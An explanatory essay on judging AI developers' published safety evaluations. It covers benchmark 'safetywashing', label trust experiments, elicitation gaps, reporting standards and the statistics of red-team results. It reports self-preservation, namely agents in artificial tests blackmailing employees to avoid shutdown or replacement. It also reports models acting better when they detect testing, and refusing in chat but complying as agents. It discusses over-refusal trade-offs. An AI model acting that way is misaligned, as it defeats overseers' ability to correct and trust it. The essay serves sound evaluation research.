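*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests a device that could work similarly. Developers who join a voluntary scheme for reporting safety information would pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. An honest developer would lose only the use of the money for a while, whereas one that planned to conceal incidents would risk losing the deposit. The deposit would have to be large compared with what the developer could gain from concealment, and someone would have to be able to detect bad faith. Even then, joining would be evidence only that a developer is willing to report accidents, and it could do so faithfully while doing little to prevent them.

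Grossman noted a further requirement of Spence's approach when he compared it with his own. Buyers need to know how closely the signal tracks quality in practice, for instance how much more reliable products with long warranties are. Readers of AI evaluations have no comparable record. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example come from reasoning about developers' incentives, and a developer that expects a weak evaluator or is overconfident might sign the contract regardless of its practices.

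### Experiments on labels and trust

Whether publishing an evaluation makes people trust a developer more is a separate question from whether it should. The closest experimental evidence is on certification labels, which indicate that someone has checked a product against a list of criteria.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Participants rated their trust in AI systems in hypothetical situations from 0 to 100. They then learned about a Swiss "Digital Trust Label" and rated the same systems again, this time told that the systems had received it. Average trust rose by 9.12 points, from 49.37 to 58.49, in high-stakes situations such as hiring or medical diagnosis. It rose by 6.57 points, from a higher starting level, in low-stakes situations such as music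 recommendation. The researchers classed the effects on trust and on willingness to use the systems as small to medium (Hedges' g of 0.27 to 0.51, which expresses the change in standard deviations). No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, so part of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

The label covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In 12 interviews before the survey, some people said that it didn't measure how accurate an AI system was and could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said the "fair user interaction" criterion meant what they had expected. In the survey, 55.3% agreed that the label addressed their concerns, but 70.9% said they would be more likely to accept the decision of an AI system that had it. Some respondents were apparently more willing to accept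 decisions because of a label that didn't address their concerns.

Later experiments added comparison groups. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues showed some participants a fictional hiring system with a "trustworthy AI" label and others the same system without one. They measured trust on seven-point scales, separating belief in the system's competence from the feeling that it was well-meaning.

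In an experiment with 128 participants, mostly in Germany, a label raised trust in competence by 0.95 points and the feeling of goodwill by 0.84. In another with 232 people, a simple label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points, and a version that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. Both groups were convenience samples recruited through social media and direct messages. In the largest experiment, with 846 people recruited to represent the UK population, trust in competence rose by roughly 0.8 points and the feeling of goodwill by 0.9 to 1.0, with no significant difference between high and low stakes. But participants were explicitly told when a system had not received a label, which may have made the unlabelled systems look worse than saying nothing would have.

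One statement participants rated was that the hiring system "cares about my well-being". An audit couldn't show that a program for sorting job applications cares about anyone, so some of the extra goodwill looks unearned. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found something similar in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, when they gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem more benevolent and easier to use, though it didn't significantly change how people judged specific situations.

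de Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less, a contrast that earlier researchers had observed with sustainability labels. If published evaluations work in the same way, a host that lists only some developers may lower trust in the rest, including any that declined to take part for good reasons.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust increased among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. The host's name therefore matters more than the presence of a seal. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment on website seals with 757 participants, sceptical consumers suspected manipulation, mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. A developer that advertises its evaluations to a suspicious public could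 therefore lose trust.

One proposed explanation for the mixed results is that a label's effect depends on how trustworthy the system already seems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a "trust tipping point", above which labels add no further trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) gives a slightly different version of the same theory, in which labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme. The larger rise in trust that Scharowski and colleagues found in high-stakes situations, where trust started lower, fits both versions.

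None of these experiments showed people a benchmark score, a system card or an evaluator's report. A label is simpler than any of those and amounts to a verdict, whereas readers have to decide for themselves what a score means. A published evaluation could have a smaller effect because few people read it, or a larger one because numbers look scientific. The experiments also can't measure how much of the extra trust was unearned overall, because most of the systems were hypothetical and so nobody could say how much trust they deserved. Researchers could easily design a direct test by showing one group H-2's mathematics score on a safety charity's website and another group the same score on a plain page, then asking both how safe they think H-2 is.

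### The case for giving credit to publication

Publishing an evaluation can let others check a developer's claims. If Halden releases the 500 fraud requests along with its score, anyone with access to H-2 can rerun the test, and a false figure could embarrass the company for years. An honest developer has less to fear from such checks, so publishing in a form that allows them is itself some evidence of honesty.

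The signal is stronger when someone is more likely to check the evaluation, and the results collected for *Evaluation Cards* suggest that checks are rare. If Halden put the chance of a rerun at 2%, a scandal that would cost it $50 million would be an expected loss of only $1 million. Halden still deserves some credit for releasing the test materials even if nobody uses them, because it can't be sure in advance that nobody will.

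Published results can also lower trust, which suggests that publication is not only good public relations. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A plain notice that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings that it was sycophantic, or about the effects of sycophancy, lowered people's moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect they would consider important, so only the fall in moral trust clearly qualified. The warnings had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. An alarming evaluation may therefore hurt a developer's reputation somewhat without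 making users much more careful.

Publishing bad results can therefore put a developer at a disadvantage. If Halden reports that H-2 helped with 30 of the 500 fraud requests, and a rival with a worse model reports nothing, readers who aren't suspicious enough of silence will prefer the rival. Readers should think worse of H-2 for the 30 failures but better of Halden for revealing them, and keep those judgements separate when comparing Halden with the rival.

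## Checking whether a safety benchmark measures safety or general capability

A benchmark with "truthfulness" or "ethics" in its name can measure little more than a model's general capability. Suppose Halden replaces H-2 with a larger model, H-3, and announces that H-3 gives more correct answers on a truthfulness test. Larger models usually know more, so H-3 might have done better even if nobody at Halden had worked on safety. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, use "safetywashing" in a narrower sense, to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They also propose a way to identify benchmarks that make this easy to do.

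### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The method ranks the same models twice, once by general capability and once by the safety benchmark, and measures how closely the two rankings agree.

1. Collect the models' scores on several capability benchmarks in a table (a matrix), with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
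2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
3. Combine the columns into one number per model, the capabilities score. This is a weighted sum of the standardised scores, with weights that spread the models out as far as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). Statisticians call this weighting the first principal component.
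4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the safety benchmark, after reversing the benchmark's scale if necessary so that a higher score means a safer model.

The third step works well when scores on the capability benchmarks are strongly correlated. With two benchmarks correlated at 0.8, the first principal component would weight them equally and account for 90% of the variance in the scores.

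The Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6S ÷ (n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here are five imaginary models and two imaginary safety benchmarks, with 5 as the top rank:

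| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Rank on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

On benchmark X, only C and D have changed places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. Anyone who knew the capability ranking could have predicted the safety ranking almost perfectly, and a developer could expect to rank higher on safety just by building a more capable model. On benchmark Y, S is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. More capable models did slightly worse, so a developer wouldn't get a good result from capability alone.

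Five models are too few to conclude much from the second figure. If the safety ranks were random, the correlation would be −0.3 or lower about a third of the time, but 0.9 or higher only one time in 24.

### The results for models from 2024 and earlier

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. They used open models such as Meta's Llama 3 and excluded closed ones such as GPT-4o for technical reasons. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a description of AI systems. The capabilities score accounted for 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models.

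The study gives correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means a correlation of 0.787, not that capability explains 78.7% of a model's safety score. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of two American college admission tests, the SAT and ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

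Ren and colleagues first looked at two tests of whether people like a model's answers, which some developers treat as a measure of alignment. The capabilities correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. They concluded that both tests largely measure capability.

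The evidence is weaker for Chatbot Arena than the 67.5% figure suggests. That figure compares one benchmark with another, whereas Chatbot Arena's 62.1% is its correlation with a combined score, which should be less noisy. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 83% with the combined score, partly because it was calculated from them, and only one (a mathematics test, at 61.5%) had a lower correlation than Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench looks much more like a typical capability benchmark by this comparison.

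Results in other areas varied widely:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not relying on stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% | 30.8% |
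| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering when the text supplies the facts | 76.8% | 83.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about deliberately tricky sentences | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% | −79.2% |
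| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general capability, and Ren and colleagues couldn't reliably predict which ones from a description of the test. For instance, ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI, possibly because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it chooses. The researchers suggested this distinction but warned against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

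How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the correlation with general capability was only 32.8% if the grader counted true answers, but 72.9% if the answers also had to be informative. Under the first rule, a model can avoid being marked wrong by declining to comment. The gap was even larger for measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while root mean squared calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. The Brier score partly rewards a model for being right, whereas the calibration error measures only calibration.

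WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and Ren and colleagues reversed its scale so that less knowledge counts as safer. More capable models have more of this knowledge, so a strong negative correlation with general capability was almost inevitable. The researchers concluded that such benchmarks are generally not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve its result just by training a more capable model. That is right for a company at the frontier. But a correlation of −87.5% still means that the benchmark closely tracks general capability, and the developer of a weak model could present the model's lack of biology knowledge as a safety achievement.

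Some of the researchers had helped build the benchmarks they were judging. WMDP and MACHIAVELLI came out well, but ETHICS, which two of the researchers had worked on, did not.

### What a high or low correlation shows

A safety property can improve with scale and still matter. A hospital that uses H-3 to answer patients' questions benefits if the model repeats fewer medical myths, whether the improvement came from safety research or from more training data. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark may measure a real safety property and also correlate highly with capability. They conclude that scientists should work on dangers that won't go away as models become more capable. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, gives the same advice.

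A high correlation therefore weakens a claim about the developer more than a claim about the model. It may be true and useful to say that H-3 repeats fewer medical myths than H-2, but the claim that Halden's investment in safety is paying off needs further evidence. A claim that H-3 is safer overall needs even more, because the same increase in capability may have increased its knowledge of pathogens.

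Comparing H-3 with other models of similar capability would help. Suppose H-2 scored 70% on the truthfulness test and H-3 scored 80%, but rival models about as capable as H-3 average 79%. Halden can truthfully advertise a ten-point rise, but at most one of those points looks like more than the usual effect of capability, and one point could easily be noise. A better comparison would be H-3 before and after its safety training, since its general capability should stay roughly constant. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have proposed rules of this kind before, but that others tend to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer benchmarks with the control built in, like the second calibration measure.

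The correlation also doesn't explain why the rankings agree. Rich companies can afford both larger models and more safety staff. If they spent money on both, a benchmark that measured only the quality of safety training would still rank their models roughly in order of capability. Ren and colleagues found similar correlations between safety scores and the amount of computing used in training, but a company's wealth could explain those too.

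A low correlation with capabilities doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, as the researchers point out. A benchmark that gave every model a random number would have a capabilities correlation close to zero. A more realistic problem is a test that a model can pass by being useless. H-2 would get 100% on Halden's fraud test if it refused every request, so a reader who sees only the refusal score can't tell whether a model is careful or overcautious. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found signs of a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering acceptable ones in results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on several tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they also refuse requests they should answer. A single underlying ability accounted for only 47% of the variance in the models' results,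 compared with 77% for three abilities.

### Repeats on newer models

The answer also depends on which models the researchers include. In Ren and colleagues' results, the correlation with general capability changes sign between base and chat models for both the ambiguous BBQ questions and CrowS-Pairs. For jailbreaks, the correlation is −31.4% in chat models and −79.2% in base models, perhaps because a weak base model can't write competent instructions for a crime even though it was never trained to refuse. The chat models were also less varied than their number suggests, because eight of the 26 were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

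*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on newer systems. It compares the scores of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents with their scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe. The headline score, F1, rewards catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across 20 models, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. Two measures taken from the same answers could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether R-Judge measures capability.

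A more basic problem with F1 is that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could quote an F1 score accurately and still mislead readers about the model's judgement.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlations can be unstable in small samples. The share of harmless records that models correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models tested, but 0.16 among 20. Among seven models, this share had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. This suggested that models that resisted harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless behaviour, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups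 of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A correlation that a developer reports from half a dozen models is therefore very weak evidence.

More capable models were not generally safer in this newer group. The combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44, across 21 models) and positively with completing ordinary tasks (0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models behave dangerously when acting as agents, found almost no relationship (0.10) between its safety scores and the models' ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *PropensityBench* used those ratings to measure general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined them as a supposed measure of alignment. The ratings are easier to defend as a measure of capability, but the two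 studies show how loosely people in the field have used them.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study, tested 53 models on 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks. It used two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity). Safety benchmarks on the same subject often failed the first check, correlating only weakly with one another. A developer therefore can't treat a good result on one bias test as a good result on bias in general. Each test may still be sound, since two tests can define "bias" differently and both be reasonable.

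The models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their results on other bias benchmarks. This fits what Ren and colleagues had found for BBQ's disambiguated questions, which mostly test reading because the text supplies the facts. Ren and colleagues had criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on these questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models, although BBQ's creators had included them only as a point of comparison. Two years later, according to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in a commercial model's release. Readers should give a developer little credit for BBQ accuracy when it is the only bias result reported.

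### Questionnaires and the behaviour of agents

A benchmark unrelated to capability may still measure what a model writes about a situation rather than what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that briefly describe a situation and ask the model to judge it or choose a response. In one of its examples, a babysitter can either keep a child safe or expose it to something lethal. Almost any model can pick the right answer, and that choice reveals very little about how the model would behave with access to a company's email.

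Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a broad conclusion about safety from such a test rests on two assumptions. The first is that a language model's answers match its behaviour once a developer has built it into an agent, using a "scaffold" of software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The second is that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others. They concentrate on the first assumption, and give four reasons to doubt it:

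- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few lines. An agent may have to notice them among hundreds of messages and files, and models often change their answers after trivial changes of wording.
- **Outputs.** The model picks from a short list, whereas an agent can combine many small actions, each harmless by itself, into something harmful.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent gets feedback and adapts, and attackers also have more chances to manipulate it over a long exchange.
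- **Internal processing.** The scaffold prompts the model to plan and reason, which can change what it does.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most direct evidence comes from experiments in which models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests as agents, even without a jailbreak. They also cite research in which agents from all the leading developers sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, although the user's requests were harmless. These scenarios were artificial, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary. They accept that models' answers might predict their behaviour as agents, but reasonably expect anyone who relies on this connection to demonstrate it.

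Their criticism applies to MACHIAVELLI as well as ETHICS, because its adventure games also offer a few written choices. MACHIAVELLI therefore does well by Ren and colleagues' standard but badly by this one. The two checks detect different faults, so a reader needs both.

Questionnaires could still be valid for narrow risks in chatbots, which act only by producing text. Halden's fraud test is an example if it uses real requests, because a scammer would want exactly the text that H-2 produces or refuses to produce. The test is much weaker evidence about an agent based on H-2 that can send emails and open bank accounts. For agents, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want tests in realistic settings with real opportunities to misbehave. They also suggest checking the test on models deliberately trained to behave badly. If it fails to catch those models, a good result from H-2 is weak evidence that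 H-2 is safe. Even a test that passes this check could miss a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

### What benchmark developers say about their own tests

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or companies. The interviewees hoped that such benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons between models and hold developers accountable, but they often did not know whether anyone used their work for these purposes. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never found out whether other developers had adopted it.

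Some participants doubted that the scores meant much. One from industry said that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and that a bad score has no clear consequences. Another worried that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety, because she had often found them to be of poor quality. A benchmark that is used for PR or is of poor quality could lead the public to trust a model too much.

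Agreeing on the right answers was also difficult. A participant who had built a mental health benchmark said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. To get enough agreement among the experts labelling his data, he had to organise training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another participant thought that a good benchmark should preserve such disagreements, since stereotypes differ between countries. A single percentage can hide disagreement about what the model should have done.

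Only one of the five creators regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that companies would soon train on any question he published, so he gave each set of questions an expiry date. The others had made no changes since publication and planned none, mostly because updates took time and money and brought little reward. A model may therefore score well on an old benchmark because it was trained on the questions, and the benchmark may not cover newer dangers, such as bad advice about weight-loss drugs.

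Li and colleagues acknowledge that their five participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, can't represent the field. But the participants in industry knew firsthand how their employers test products, and they said their own safety evaluations didn't use published benchmarks. They relied on red-teaming, usage records and user feedback, little of which companies share. If Halden works the same way, the benchmark scores it publishes may have played no part in its decision to release H-3. A customer could ask which tests did influence the decision, and whether any result would have stopped the release.

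## Checking whether the published results support the safety claim

Suppose Halden publishes the tests that influenced its decision to release H-3, and that these tests concern real dangers. It reports that H-3 correctly answered 62% of a set of questions about problems in biology laboratories, and concludes that the model couldn't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The score alone doesn't support that conclusion. A reader needs to trace a chain of four links:

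1. The result: H-3 answered 62% of the questions correctly.
2. The threshold: Halden would have treated a score of 75% or more as a sign of danger.
3. The explanation: 75% is the average score of human experts, and Halden believes that a model weaker than an expert couldn't guide a novice through the work.
4. The conclusion: H-3 couldn't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

The argument can fail at any step. The 62% may understate H-3's ability because Halden didn't try hard to get good answers from it. Halden may have no threshold, or may have chosen one after seeing the score. The explanation may be wrong, since a novice could benefit from a model that knows less than an expert. The conclusion may also be broader than the test supports, as "H-3 is safe" certainly would be.

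*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that the explanation usually depends on. Evaluators must have thought of every serious way the model could cause harm. The test task must be a necessary step towards causing harm, so that a model that fails it can't do the dangerous task either. Evaluators must also have got the model to perform as well as it can. Readers can use this list without accepting the paper's proposal that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so a strict version of the rule might stop a lot of AI development.

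### Missing explanations in the 2025 reports

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, many of which looked strong, indicated safety.

His biology example from OpenAI concerns o3, a model released in April 2025. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, meaning almost too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what results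 would have changed it.

OpenAI may have had a good reason, since answering written questions better than an expert is different from guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. But if so, even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't have shown that o3 was dangerous, so a lower score could hardly have been the reason for thinking it safe.

Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, but its published results didn't establish this. It said it relied mainly on tests of attacks on computer networks. For three simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done very well. He thought Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous, although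 the company hadn't given its thresholds.

None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman judged only public documents, and the companies may have had better arguments in private. But a customer or official who reads only the public report can't assess those arguments, and should treat the safety claim as unsupported.

One commenter, Noosphere89, partly defended the companies. He thought extremely high thresholds were probably necessary because the tests didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job, and so exaggerated how useful models would be in practice. This is a possible third link that a company could have written down. Even so, he couldn't see why Anthropic had judged Opus 4 potentially dangerous but not the smaller Sonnet 4. Another commenter, M. Y. Zuo, asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation, and Stein-Perlman didn't answer him in the thread.

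A third commenter, perepelart, complained that Anthropic had given few details about tests in which Claude blackmailed developers who tried to replace it. Stein-Perlman replied that his review covered capabilities because the companies' safety claims depended on them. Anthropic said its case for safety at that time didn't rest on its alignment tests. Stein-Perlman was also unsure how much any of this mattered, since he didn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions about safeguards or release very much.

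### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions and several attempts. If evaluators do this badly, a dangerous model can get a reassuring score. Stein-Perlman thought the companies' scores were substantially, and sometimes massively, below their models' real abilities. He admitted his examples were cherry-picked, because companies disclosed too little for a systematic study.

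Anthropic, for example, tested two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference, which may have had an innocent cause.

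The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. The score over several attempts is fairer when the user can tell which attempt worked, as a programmer often can by running the code. It is less relevant to a biology novice who can't recognise the correct answer among ten.

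A commenter, sanxiyn, claimed to have found previously unknown software vulnerabilities with Sonnet 4 and attributed evaluators' failure to do so to lack of skill. He gave no details because he was still reporting the flaws, so this is only weak evidence. A year later, thezvi made the same complaint in *Claude Opus 5*, arguing that some of that model's failures in experiments didn't reveal a real limit, because no smart user would let it sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study.

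### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned complaints like these into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has six parts:

- what danger the test is relevant to, and what result would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability;
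- how many questions it has, and how the evaluators wrote and graded them;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards active, and how they elicited its abilities;
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty;
- how humans did on the same test, or why a human comparison wouldn't make sense;
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion.

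A developer can keep dangerous details secret and still get credit if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades only the quality of reporting. Halden could get full marks for an honest, complete description of a useless test, though a reader could then tell that the test was useless.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Two of them usually graded each test separately before all three discussed it, though only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as those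 for human and automatic grading, so the maximum score is 23.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and 16 were at least partly met. No report came close to meeting all 16 for a single test. The best results were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model helps with laboratory problems, but they left out different information. Google DeepMind reported the uncertainty in its score but no human comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

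No report met the other seven criteria. Among other things, the companies didn't give an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed their conclusion. The last omission matters most for checking the safety claim, because without that account readers can't tell whether the conclusion depended on the results. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but hadn't explained how it would combine them into an overall judgement.

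Two of the researchers' examples show how omissions can mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's creators later required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

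Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other developers' reporting at the time was probably worse. The three reports are now old, and reporting seemed to the researchers to have become more detailed over time. They also thought reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

### What a clean result can establish

Better reporting wouldn't solve every problem. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a computer might still succeed if somebody gave it better tools or instructions. They describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers later gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws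 on a single attempt and 100% over several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart's objection is weaker for misuse than for AI systems that act on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. This is possible in principle if the company gives evaluators a version without safety training and prevents anyone from stealing the model. But a system pursuing its own aims might use abilities no human had managed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart also think that tests can't reliably predict what the next model will do, because dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

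*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) responds to the wider scepticism about safety tests. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, argues that tests are informative once evaluators state exactly which claim they are testing, for example that a model's rate of harmful answers is below a certain level.

Suppose H-3 refuses all 500 of Halden's requests for help with fraud. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, and the requests are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^500. Kaur gives the number of requests needed to make such a result unlikely, with a probability below 5%, at each rate:

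| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 500 requests | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Halden could therefore claim with 95% confidence that H-3 gives harmful answers to fewer than about 0.6% of such requests. (This figure is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests.) That limit may be low enough for fraud requests, but a model that helped with one in 10,000 requests for a biological weapon would almost certainly pass the same test, and could be catastrophic.

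A reader can use the same calculation in Bayes' rule. If she thinks H-3's rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 500 requests should raise her probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 93%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise that probability only to 56%. For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

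Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When a test uses 520 requests to decide between harmful-answer rates of 1% and 0.5%, a result with no harmful answers carries about 1.4 times as much information as a result with exactly one. Both results favor the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers on average.

These calculations assume that the requests resemble what people will really ask, and that they are independent. If Halden wrote 50 requests and paraphrased each ten times, the resulting 500 might provide only as much information as about 260 independent requests, even with a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between paraphrases. Readers often can't make such corrections. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of failures and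 trials.

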